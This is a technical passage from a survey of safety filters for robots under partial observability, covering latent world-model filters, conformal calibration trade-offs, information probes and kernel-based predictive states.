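In the experiment on the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter had to make the arm lift the pan before the wax overheated. An ordinary camera shows little until some of the wax has melted, while an infrared camera shows the heat directly. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs under human control. They labelled a moment as a failure if the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

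They then trained three world models, each with a latent safety filter. One model received only camera images, another received both camera and infrared images, and the third received only camera images but had to reproduce the infrared images during training. They tested each filter in 20 trials, in which the arm's normal policy just held the pan in place.

| World model | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | Wrong predictions of safety, up to 16 steps ahead | When the filter intervened |
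|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 15% | 17% | early on average, but very variable |
| Camera and infrared | 100% | 2% | just before the limit |
| Camera, with infrared in training only | 100% | 10% | earlier and more variable |

Each trial ended with either a safe lift or a failure reported by the filter's own classifier. The 85% is therefore the share of trials without a lift, and the wax may not have overheated in every one of them. Even with 20 lifts in 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

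The camera-only filter failed even though it intervened early, at an average brightness of 0.59, well below the limit. Its fallback policy then rarely lifted the pan. When its world model simulated a lift, it wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat, so the policy learned to avoid lifting. In about nine in ten of its wrong predictions, the model labelled a safe outcome as unsafe. An overly cautious model can therefore cause an accident by labelling as unsafe the one action that would prevent it.

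In one simulation, a vehicle starts on a hot plate and must leave before it burns, but the camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has left. Failures therefore appear in the training images only off the plate. A policy trained on camera images alone learned to stay on the plate, where the vehicle burned without the camera showing it. With infrared images as well, the policy accelerated the vehicle off the plate in time.

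Infrared images helped even when the robot had them only during training. They can't add information to a single camera image, but the latent state also summarises earlier images and actions, and the model learned how these relate to heat. The filter still couldn't measure the current temperature, which probably explains why it intervened early and at less consistent temperatures.

### A bottle that may contain rice

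For the prediction gap, the arm tipped an opaque bottle, and the failure was a spill of rice. The camera shows a spill clearly, but it doesn't show beforehand whether the bottle contains any rice. Kim and colleagues compared a camera-only world model with one that also received data from touch sensors. The filter worked as follows:

1. A policy proposed the next 16 movements.
2. The world model predicted their consequences, and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill in each predicted frame.
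3. If the highest of these probabilities was below a threshold, the arm carried out the first eight movements and the policy made a new proposal. Otherwise the arm stayed still.

Each model's threshold was set from recorded spills using the conformal lemma, so that on average at most 12% of the movements that cause a spill should pass.

| World model | Threshold | Filled bottles that the filter let pour | Harmless pours that it allowed |
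|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | about 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | about 14% | 60% |

The camera-only model assigned a very low spill probability to some pours that did spill. To catch most spills, its threshold had to be so low that it also blocked most harmless pours. A filter that used no sensors and allowed a random 14% of pours would have stopped as many spills as the camera-only filter and allowed almost as many harmless pours. Adding touch made the filter much better, though it still blocked 40% of harmless pours.

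### Why calibration doesn't limit needless refusals

The threshold and its guarantee depend only on the scores of unsafe cases. With 49 such cases, for example, a filter can refuse every action whose danger score is at least the lowest of the 49. By the conformal lemma, a new unsafe action then gets through with probability at most 2%.

The bound holds even if the score is a random number between 0 and 1. The lowest of 49 random numbers is 0.02 on average, so the filter accepts about 2% of all actions, safe or unsafe. It meets its guarantee but refuses about 98% of the safe actions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that a warning system can avoid missing any danger by always giving a warning.

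A designer could instead set the threshold from safe cases, as UNISafe does to limit false alarms, but this would put no bound on missed dangers. One threshold can keep both errors low only if safe and unsafe cases get different scores. Luo and colleagues show that even with unlimited calibration data, the overlap between the two score distributions determines the best possible trade-off between these errors.

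Too little data makes the trade-off worse. For warning systems that use only the order of the scores, Luo and colleagues prove that with $T$ unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate of $\epsilon$, the false alarm rate is at least $1 - (1+T)\epsilon$. With 30 unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate of 1%, at least 69% of safe situations trigger a warning, however good the score is. With 99 examples, this lower bound falls to zero.

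A good score can make false alarms rare. Luo and colleagues measured a false alarm rate below 1% in many of the tests of their driver-warning system, which used a model that predicts the paths of other cars. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives a warning when a robot's state is similar to one that a person has flagged as unsafe. The bound on missed failures holds for any similarity measure, but the choice of measure affects the number of false alarms.

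### How much an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a test that a designer can run before building a filter. It estimates the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$, which is the amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. The remaining entropy is hard to compute, so they train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of the world model's image encoder. The probe's average log-loss is at least $H(Y \mid X)$, so subtracting it from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the information. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives a share between 0 and 1.

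| Observation | Simulated vehicle | Wax |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Infrared | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.85 |

For the simulated vehicle, the probe's accuracy was 86% with the camera and 98% with infrared, a far smaller difference. Accuracy can be high simply because failures are uncommon. Suppose 10% of images are unsafe, and a probe can only divide the images into one half with no failures and another half with 20%. "Safe" is still the best guess for every image, so the accuracy is 90%, the same as guessing without the images, although the information share is about 0.23.

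A low value doesn't prove that the information is missing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decode them. Similarly, a linear probe can miss information that a larger network could extract. In the simulation, the value for both sensors together is slightly below that for infrared alone, although an extra sensor can't reduce the true information. The wax values are also rough because only four test runs were available.

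The test also ignores history. The model that received infrared images only during training scored 0.15, yet its filter lifted the pan in every trial. A designer who relied on this score would have rejected a filter that worked. Kim and colleagues therefore also check how well the latent state classifies safety after five steps of history, and how well the world model predicts safety up to 16 steps ahead. The wrong predictions in the wax table come from this last check, the one that detects a prediction gap.

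### One latent value, one decision

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a general reason why these filters fail. A latent filter is a function $r(z, u)$ of the latent value $z$ and the proposed action $u$. If the encoder gives two states the same latent value, the filter must make the same decision about $u$ in both. If $u$ is safe in only one of them, the filter will either accept it in the unsafe state or refuse it in the safe one, however good its classifier or threshold is.

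A neural network's output almost never takes exactly the same value twice, so recorded data rarely show the problem directly. Mootz and colleagues therefore group recorded transitions into cells with similar latent values and actions. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

For example, 80 safe and 20 unsafe transitions might fall into four cells:

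| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 15 |

Cells B, C and D contain unsafe transitions, so the overlap is $(25 + 20 + 5)/80$, or 62.5%. To accept no unsafe transitions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject all 50 safe transitions in these cells. Half of them are in cell B, which has only one unsafe transition. If the filter accepted cell B, it would miss 5% of the unsafe transitions but reject only 31% of the safe ones.

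The proof for any number of cells is short. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions. A filter that accepts no unsafe transition must refuse every cell with $b_j \ge 1$, so the share of safe transitions that it refuses is at least

$$\frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The overlap depends on cell size. If the cells were small enough to hold only one transition each, the overlap would be zero for any encoder that gives every transition its own latent value. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it doesn't limit a filter whose classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

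### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block stands at a random place. The encoder receives camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action is a hazard if the ball hits a wall or the block during the action or while it brakes afterwards.

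The first design trains the world model without safety labels, then trains a classifier to predict hazards from the model's latent state. The second includes the labels in the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and uses the labels to train a separate encoder for the filter alone. All three designs were calibrated to a permitted miss rate of 2%.

They also made 600 pairs of scenes to test whether each latent state kept information about the block. The scenes in each pair had the same ball and action and differed only in the block's position, which made the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

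| Design | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs judged correctly | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without labels | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30% |
| Labels added to its training | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16% |

With the world model trained without labels, the filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. It refused the action in 484 pairs, although the action was safe in one scene of each, and accepted it in the other 116, although it was dangerous in one scene of each. The filter still met the 2% limit, which applies to all hazards together. A filter that catches nearly all the wall hazards can therefore meet the limit while missing a much larger share of the hazards the block causes. A designer who wants a limit for each kind of hazard has to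 calibrate the filter on each kind separately.

The refusals also affected the planner. The table below gives the share of reachable goals that the ball reached and the share of all episodes that ended in a collision.

| Filter | Goals reached | Collisions with a wall | Collisions with the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| World model trained without labels | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels added to its training | 32% | 0% | 1% |
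| Separate encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder was the most useful, but the ball hit walls more often with its filter than with the other two. Its advantage also depends on the permitted miss rate. At 0.2%, its filter refused 28% of safe actions, while the others refused 67% and 64%. At 20%, all three refused about 4%.

The separate encoder did best on both overlap and the share of safe actions refused, but the two numbers measure different things. The world model trained without labels had an overlap of about 96%, yet its trained filter refused only 30% of safe actions, partly because the filter could make different decisions within the same cell and could miss 2% of hazards. Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can learn from its input. The same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the true state, including the block's position, but only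 16% with the separate encoder. All these results come from one maze and one world model.

### Discarded or never sensed

The separate encoder could recover the block because the camera images showed it. But if two states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent value. So retraining can recover what an encoder has discarded, but not what the sensors never measured. To find out why a filter performs badly, a designer can train a new encoder on the safety labels alone. If the new encoder separates safe from unsafe cases, the old one had discarded the information. If it fails, the cause might be the sensors, but it could also be too little data or a weak network.

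For wax and rice, single camera images lacked most of the information the filter needed. Past images and actions can sometimes replace the missing measurement, as they did with the wax, because the model could learn how they relate to heat. An opaque bottle has no such history if it was filled out of the camera's view. The designer then has to add a sensor, let the robot test the bottle safely, or accept many refusals.

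World models often discard information because their training doesn't require them to keep it. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, study models that learn to predict their own next latent state. A further training term keeps the latent values spread out, since otherwise the encoder could give every image the same value and predict perfectly. They prove that an encoder can reach the best possible training score while dropping every unstable variable, that is, every variable that grows without limit unless the controller corrects it. For example, an encoder could keep the swing of a robot's arm and drop the tilt of its body, provided the tilt doesn't affect the arm. The arm's motion would still be perfectly predictable, but no controller could keep the robot upright using only that latent state.

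Their remedy is to have another network reconstruct the robot's actions from the latent states at the start and end of a short sequence. In linear systems, exact reconstruction forces the encoder to keep every direction of the state that the actions can change within that sequence. This helps with tilt, but it doesn't require the encoder to keep information about an obstacle that the robot can't move. The maze experiment used this training method for its world model, and the latent state still left out the block.

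### Dangers that cause no prediction error

A robot can also check its world model while it operates. The filter of Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that region. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The prediction error rose, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle in time. However, the disagreement between several networks, which UNISafe measures, stayed low.

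This works because the extra speed shows in the images. But a variable that never affects the latent state causes no prediction error. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart that balances a pole on a short track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rate of rotation but drops the cart's position and speed. In two simulated runs, the pole starts in the same position but the carts start at different places and speeds. One cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds, yet the latent states, commands and prediction errors are identical throughout. A monitor that receives only latent states and commands therefore cannot distinguish the runs.

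A fixed extra safety margin can cover a variable missing from the learned state if that variable always settles back into a limited range, but no fixed margin is large enough if the variable can grow without limit and safety keeps falling as it grows.

They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart. Half had an additional training term that required a linear formula to recover the cart's position from the latent state. This reduced the typical error in the recovered position from 14 centimetres to 0.6. They then estimated how much the cart's safety, measured from 0 at the end of the track to 1 at its centre, could vary between states with nearly the same latent value. The additional term reduced the median variation from 0.80 to 0.03. The prediction error did not reflect this improvement and was slightly larger on average for the better encoders.

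All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in the tests, so the difference was in how much safety the designer could establish from the latent state. The extra training term also required the cart's true position for every training example, so the designer had to know in advance which variable mattered and be able to measure it.

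## Predicting observations instead of states: kernel methods

An encoder can fail by dropping a hidden variable that matters. A predictive state summarizes the history as predictions about future observations under future actions, so it contains no hidden variables. The agent can test each prediction against what it later observes. Cheng and colleagues combine predictive states with kernel methods, which represent probability distributions through samples, and propose a safe learning agent that never computes a belief.

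### A state made of predictions

After the cleaning robot in the three-cell corridor drove right and read "door", its belief was $(0.08,\ 0.20,\ 0.72)$. Instead of this belief, it could store the probability that its next reading will be "door" if it waits, and the probability that it will be "door" if it drives left. Each pairing of actions with readings is called a test.

| Test | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | Prediction |
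|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then read "door" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | $p_1 = 0.68$ |
| Drive left, then read "door" | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.26 | $p_2 = 0.40$ |

The two predictions carry the same information as the belief, since only one belief gives both numbers. The robot can calculate its risk of falling on the next drive to the right directly from them, as $1.2 + p_1/6 - 5p_2/3$, which is about 65%. The first test alone wouldn't be enough because it doesn't distinguish cell 1 from cell 3.

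Suppose the robot now waits and reads "no door". The new prediction for a test is the probability of this reading followed by the test's outcome, divided by the probability of this reading. The robot already has the divisor, called the evidence, because it equals $1 - p_1$. The new predictions are $0.16/0.32 = 0.50$ for the first test and $0.169/0.32 = 0.53$ for the second, and the risk falls to about 40%, the same as the Bayes filter gives.

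Littman and Sutton proposed predictive states in 2001. A POMDP with $n$ states needs at most $n$ tests. All the numbers in the update are frequencies of readings, so a robot can learn them without being told its cell. But the coefficients in the risk formula came from knowing where the stairs are, and a robot without a model has to learn them from recorded falls.

### Distributions as averages of kernels

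A sensor with continuous readings allows infinitely many tests. *Predictive State Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) covers this case by defining the predictive state as the expected value of a list of features of the future observations. The features are chosen so that this expected value determines the distribution of those observations, and kernels supply features with this property.

A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2\sigma^2}$ is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The mean embedding of a distribution is the average similarity of its samples to each point $u$:

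$$m(u) = \mathbb{E}[k(u, X)].$$

With a Gaussian kernel, no two distributions have the same embedding. For example, the belief with humps at $+2.4$ and $-2.4$ has the same mean and variance as $N(0,\ 6.6)$, but with $\sigma = 1$ its embedding at the centre is 0.15, compared with 0.36 for the Gaussian.

An embedding also gives expected values without an integral. If a cost function is a weighted sum of kernels, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j k(x, u_j)$, its expected value is $\sum_j w_j m(u_j)$. Such sums and their limits form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Fukumizu, Song and Gretton (2010) warn in *Kernel Bayes' Rule* that the estimate is not guaranteed to be good for functions outside this space.

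That exclusion matters for safety because a chance constraint uses a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe set, while every function in the Gaussian kernel's space is continuous. A designer can replace that function with a smooth cost that is at least 1 throughout a bounded unsafe set and positive elsewhere. The expected cost is then an upper bound on the probability that the state is unsafe, but the bound is loose if the cost falls off slowly outside the set.

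### Bayes' rule from recorded pairs

The kernel Bayes' rule of Fukumizu and colleagues updates an embedding using $n$ recorded pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ of a state and a reading. Let $G_X$ and $G_Y$ be the $n \times n$ tables of similarities between the recorded states and between the recorded readings, and let $m_0$ list the old embedding's values at the recorded states. For a new reading $y$, the rule computes

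$$\mu = n\,(G_X + n\lambda_1 I)^{-1} m_0, \qquad \rho = \Lambda G_Y \big( (\Lambda G_Y)^2 + \lambda_2 I \big)^{-1} \Lambda\, k_Y(y),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix with $\mu$ on its diagonal and $k_Y(y)$ lists the similarities of $y$ to the recorded readings. The new embedding is $\sum_i \rho_i\, k(\cdot, X_i)$. The first formula reweights the recorded states to match the old belief, and the second shifts the weight towards pairs whose reading resembles $y$.

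In the corridor, the rule reduces to counting when $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are close to zero and the kernel is 1 for identical cells or readings and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot has 100 recorded pairs, and its predicted belief after driving right is $(0.05,\ 0.50,\ 0.45)$, as before.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pairs | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Pairs with the reading "door" | 40 | 6 | 16 | 62 |
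| Weight of each pair, $\mu_i$ | 0.10 | 1.67 | 2.25 | – |
| Total weight of the "door" pairs | 4 | 10 | 36 | 50 |
| New belief | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1 |

This is the exact belief, and the robot computed it without evaluating an observation likelihood. A Gaussian kernel works the same way but uses similar readings instead of identical ones. When the pairs come from a simulator, the rule can use all of them, whereas approximate Bayesian computation discards every simulated reading that isn't close enough to the real one.

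The regularisation constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ keep the matrix inversions stable. The second formula squares $\Lambda G_Y$ because some weights in $\mu$ can be negative, which would make an ordinary inversion unreliable. But regularisation also shrinks the new weights. In the counting example, they sum to $s^2/(s^2 + \lambda_2)$ instead of 1, where $s$ is the total weight of the matching pairs. With $\lambda_2 = 100$, the sum is 0.96 for the "door" reading, where $s = 50$, but 0.20 for a rarer reading with $s = 5$, so the estimated risk for the rarer reading would be a fifth of the correct figure.

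When a reading is unlike any in the records, a Gaussian kernel gives it almost no similarity to them, so all the weights and the estimated risk approach zero. Fukumizu and colleagues say that estimates far from the training data are unreliable. Here the estimate is also likely to understate the risk, which is the dangerous direction, so a designer should have the agent treat a low total weight as a warning.

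Inverting the matrices takes about $n^3$ operations, or $10^{12}$ for 10,000 pairs, and a filter has to repeat the second inversion after every reading because $\mu$ changes. An approximation of rank $r$ reduces this to about $n r^2$ operations, or $10^8$ with $r = 100$. Under smoothness conditions, the error for a given reading provably shrinks like $n^{-4/27}$, so halving it takes about 108 times as much data, although Fukumizu and colleagues expect it to shrink much faster in practice. *Kernel Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization* (2016) still called the theory of the rule largely incomplete.

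The rule also needs the true state in every training pair. Boots, Gretton and Gordon (2013) removed this requirement in *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* by embedding future observations instead of hidden states. Their models handle continuous actions and observations, and they predicted better than competing methods on several benchmarks.

### A safety constraint over a finite window

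Cheng and colleagues add a safety constraint to this approach. After every history $h_t$, their agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+W} r(s_{t'}) \,\Big|\, h_t, \pi\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+W} c_i(s_{t'}) \,\Big|\, h_t, \pi\Big] \le \bar C_i \ \text{ for each } i.$$

The reward $r$ and the risks $c_i$ depend on the hidden state. If $c$ is 1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere, the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps in the window. The constraint applies after every history, so it rules out policies like the rover's, which entered the rocky tunnel after a bad reading. But it doesn't cover steps beyond the window, and a limit of 0.01 per window allows one expected unsafe step over 100 consecutive windows. The constraint also doesn't require the agent to reach a goal, although the abstract describes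 the aim as safe reachability.

Five operators make the predictions. Each is a linear map between feature spaces, the continuous counterpart of a table of test probabilities:

- The one-step forward operator predicts the next reading for any action.
- The forward operator predicts the next $W$ readings for any sequence of $W$ actions.
- The shift operator updates the forward operator after a new action and reading.
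- The shifted forward operator is the result of that update.
- The extended forward operator predicts the next reading together with the $W$ readings after it.

In the corridor, the shift is the step that turned the predictions 0.68 and 0.40 into 0.50 and 0.53.

### Reading hidden risk from observations

The operators predict readings, but the constraint is about states, so Cheng and colleagues connect the two with link functions. A risk link function $m$ assigns a number to each reading so that the average of these numbers, given the hidden state, equals the risk in that state.

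Suppose the robot knows it is in cell 2, which has risk 0, or cell 3, which has risk 1. The link function must satisfy $0.8\,m(\text{door}) + 0.2\,m(\text{no door}) = 1$ for cell 3 and $0.2\,m(\text{door}) + 0.8\,m(\text{no door}) = 0$ for cell 2. The solution is $m(\text{door}) = 4/3$ and $m(\text{no door}) = -1/3$. Neither value is a probability, but if the robot correctly assigns probability 0.68 to "door", the expected value of $m$ is $0.68 \times 4/3 - 0.32 \times 1/3 = 0.8$, which is the robot's probability of being in cell 3.

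A worse sensor requires a link function with more extreme values. If the sensor reads "door" with probability 0.51 in cell 3 and 0.49 in cell 2, the link function has to be 25.5 for "door" and $-24.5$ for "no door". An error of 0.01 in the predicted probability of "door" then changes the estimated risk by 0.5, compared with 0.017 for the original sensor.

With continuous states, some risks have simple link functions. If a sensor reports the position $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the link function for the risk $x^2$ is $o^2 - \sigma^2$. But a risk that jumps from 0 to 1 at the top step has no exact link function for this sensor, because averaging any function over Gaussian noise gives a smooth function of $x$. Cheng and colleagues prove that link functions exist for risks inside their Hilbert space when the observations can be inverted, but the indicator of an unsafe set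 is outside the Gaussian kernel's space.

### How the agent learns

The proposed algorithm has three stages:

1. It fits the operators to recorded histories, actions and readings by regression, with a penalty on large operators.
2. It improves the policy by gradient steps on the predicted reward minus the predicted excess risk, multiplied by a price that adjusts like the Lagrange multiplier in Safe SLAC.
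3. After each episode, it refits the link functions to the rewards and risks that the agent actually received.

The last stage requires measuring the risk during training, as the infrared camera would for the pan of wax. Like any learned risk estimate, the link function needs examples of harm. Cheng and colleagues prove a theorem about the final policy, but they don't bound the harm done during training. The proof assumes that the optimisation reaches a saddle point, where neither the policy nor the Lagrange multipliers can be improved, but gradient steps on a flexible policy may stop elsewhere.

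The paper reports no experiment, so the case for the method rests on its mathematics.

### What the sample bound leaves out

The main theorem states that the learned policy is nearly optimal and nearly within its risk limits if the number of training samples $|K|$ satisfies

$$|K| > \tilde{O}\big( (n_1 n_2)^2\, n_3\, \bar c\, \log(2/\delta)^3 \big).$$

Here $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the numbers of features that describe the future readings, the future actions and the history, $\bar c$ is a constant whose value the paper doesn't give, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With ten features of each kind and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression is about 5 million times $\bar c$.

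The permitted error $\epsilon$ doesn't appear, although the theorem says it can be arbitrarily small, which no fixed amount of data can achieve. The slowest error term in the paper's first theorem shrinks like $|K|^{-1/4}$. Solving it for $|K|$ gives the same factor $\log(2/\delta)^3$, but also a factor of $1/\epsilon^4$ and the square of $n_3$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the required $|K|$ rises from 5 million to 500 billion. That is still polynomial, but the step from operator errors to errors in reward and risk is a separate theorem whose proof the paper omits.

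The abstract states a bound for infinitely many observations and actions, and the proof obtains it by describing them with finitely many features. The proof assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of each covariance matrix is above some $\gamma > 0$. If kernel values are at most 1, the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so there can be no more than $1/\gamma$ features. A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, which make its embeddings unique. A designer who keeps only finitely many of them to meet the assumption can no longer be sure that two different distributions have different embeddings.

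The number of features can also grow quickly with the length of the window. If each reading and each action has ten features and the designer uses all their products over five steps, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both 100,000, so $(n_1 n_2)^2$ is $10^{20}$.

### "Almost surely" and with probability 1 − δ

The abstract says that the approach guarantees safety almost surely. As *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) defines the term, that means with probability exactly 1. Cheng and colleagues' theorem instead states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

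$$\tilde V \ge V^* - \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde C_i \le \bar C_i + \epsilon \ \text{ for each } i,$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable reward.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 expected unsafe steps per window, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. In 95% of training runs, the agent learns a policy with at most 0.02 expected unsafe steps per window, twice the limit. The theorem gives no bound for the other 5%. Even with $\epsilon = \delta = 0$, the policy could still have 0.01 expected unsafe steps per window, while almost-sure safety requires zero.

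Two details weaken the statement further. The tilde marks the agent's estimates, so the inequality, read literally, limits the estimated risk, and the true risk could be higher by the estimation error. The bound on the operators' errors also holds with probability $1 - 3\delta$ in the proof but $1 - \delta$ in the statement. A designer could compensate for a known $\epsilon$ by training with the stricter limit $\bar C_i - \epsilon$, if some policy can meet it. The theorem would then give an ordinary high-probability bound on expected risk, which would be useful but is a different kind of guarantee from a shield's.

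### When readings determine the belief

The construction assumes undercompleteness, which means that the distribution of readings determines the distribution over states. Formally, if the operator $O$ maps a belief to a distribution of readings, there must be an operator $Q$ such that $Q(O(b)) = b$ for every belief $b$.

The corridor's door sensor fails this test. The beliefs $(0.08,\ 0.20,\ 0.72)$ and $(0.72,\ 0.20,\ 0.08)$ both give "door" a probability of 0.68, but the risk of a fall on the next drive is 65% for one and 7% for the other. An ordinary camera above the wax also fails if pans at different temperatures look identical.

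In a finite problem, undercompleteness requires at least as many possible readings as states. In a continuous problem, it is harder to satisfy than it looks. Cheng and colleagues' appendix defines $Q$ as an integral with weights between 0 and 1, which can never return a density above 1 and so can't recover a belief concentrated within a few centimetres. Even the two-cell example needs weights of $4/3$ and $-1/3$. The argument probably needs only a limit on how much $Q$ magnifies errors, but a position sensor with Gaussian noise fails that condition too. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a ripple in the belief with a period of 20 centimetres is about 140 times weaker in the distribution of readings. A ripple with a period of 10 centimetres is about 370 million times weaker, and recovering it would magnify any error by the same factor.

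*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) studies a measurable version of the assumption for finite POMDPs. The paper represents the observation probabilities as a matrix with one column per state and defines a problem as $\alpha$-weakly revealing if the matrix's smallest singular value is at least $\alpha$. This singular value is the factor by which the sensor shrinks the difference between states that is hardest to see. It is 0.6 for the two-cell sensor and 0.02 for the worse sensor. The inverses, 1.7 and 50, are the error magnifications found above.

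When there are more states than readings, their condition uses sequences of $m$ readings under each possible sequence of actions. The corridor meets this condition with $m = 2$, because driving left separates cells 1 and 3. These sequences are tests as defined for predictive states, and *GEC* (2022) uses these same sequences as the predictive state of a weakly revealing POMDP.

Without any such condition, learning can take impractically many episodes. Liu and colleagues describe a combination lock with a good and a bad hidden state. At each step, one secret action keeps the agent in the good state, and any other action moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The readings are the same in both states until the last step, so the agent can only try whole sequences of actions. With four actions and 20 steps, there are $4^{19}$, or about 275 billion, possible sequences. For locks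 of this kind, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

Under this condition, Liu and colleagues' algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and readings, the length of an episode, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\epsilon$. It keeps every model whose likelihood for the recorded data is close to the maximum, picks the one whose best policy has the highest predicted return, follows that policy for an episode and adds the result to its data. If revealing the state takes $m$ steps, the bound also grows with $A^m$, where $A$ is the number of actions. Liu and colleagues prove that the dependence on $1/\alpha$ and an exponential dependence on $m$ are unavoidable.

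This theorem is stronger than Cheng and colleagues', but it doesn't solve their problem. The algorithm evaluates the likelihood of whole records and is impractical even for tiny models, because a direct implementation takes time exponential in a quantity that is 330 for the three-cell corridor over ten steps. It also has no safety constraint. Choosing the most promising model is a good way to explore, but a model that wrongly leaves out the stairs is often the most promising one.

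A designer can sometimes supply the missing information by giving the agent an action that measures the hidden state. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies the case where measuring has negative effects later. It proves that finite problems with such an action are weakly revealing within two steps if the reward depends only on the observed part of the state.

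Zaccaria and colleagues use short windows of recent history instead of predictive states. Cheng and colleagues did not test their algorithm, but Zaccaria and colleagues tested theirs on a small grid world, where it converged for several window lengths.

### The costs of doing without a belief

An agent that predicts observations needs no list of hidden states, no formula for the observation likelihood and no integral over states, and it can check its predictions against data. But the difficulties of filtering return when the agent estimates risk. To recover the risk from predicted readings, it must invert the mapping from states to readings, at least for the part of the state that determines the risk. This inversion magnifies errors most where the sensor provides the least information about the danger.

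The kernel does part of what the model would do, because its width determines how strongly each record influences an estimate. With a Gaussian kernel 1 metre wide, positions 20 centimetres before and 20 centimetres past the top step have a similarity of 0.92, so records from the safe side strongly influence the estimate for the unsafe side. A width of 10 centimetres separates them, but in a 12-dimensional state, two points that differ by just one width in each coordinate have a similarity of 0.0025, so most new situations would have almost no similarity to any record.

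Data that cover the relevant situations may still not be enough if an agent with memory collected them. In *Revealing After Overwriting*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) construct pairs of small POMDPs in which the readings reveal the state, the records cover the relevant histories and the new policy needs no memory. That policy's value differs by ½ between the two models, but telling them apart takes a number of recorded episodes that grows like $4^{H-1}$, where $H$ is the episode's length, or about 270 million for 15 steps. The recording agent's memory makes the states look easy to distinguish, while a reset erases the evidence that would show which model is true. The result concerns reward, but it also applies to a policy's expected risk if the designer treats the risk as a negative reward. Cheng and colleagues fit their operators to recorded data before training the policy, so it matters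 what kind of agent collected those data.

Recent work replaces the fixed kernel with neural networks. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) learns predictive states with a recurrent network to generate sequences. *VJEPA* (2026) describes its world model as a neural predictive state that compresses the distribution of the future into a latent vector. The model predicts learned features of future observations instead of the observations themselves, without using rewards or observation likelihoods. A network can learn which situations are similar, so the designer doesn't have to choose a kernel. But it also reintroduces an encoder that can discard information about a danger and still predict accurately.
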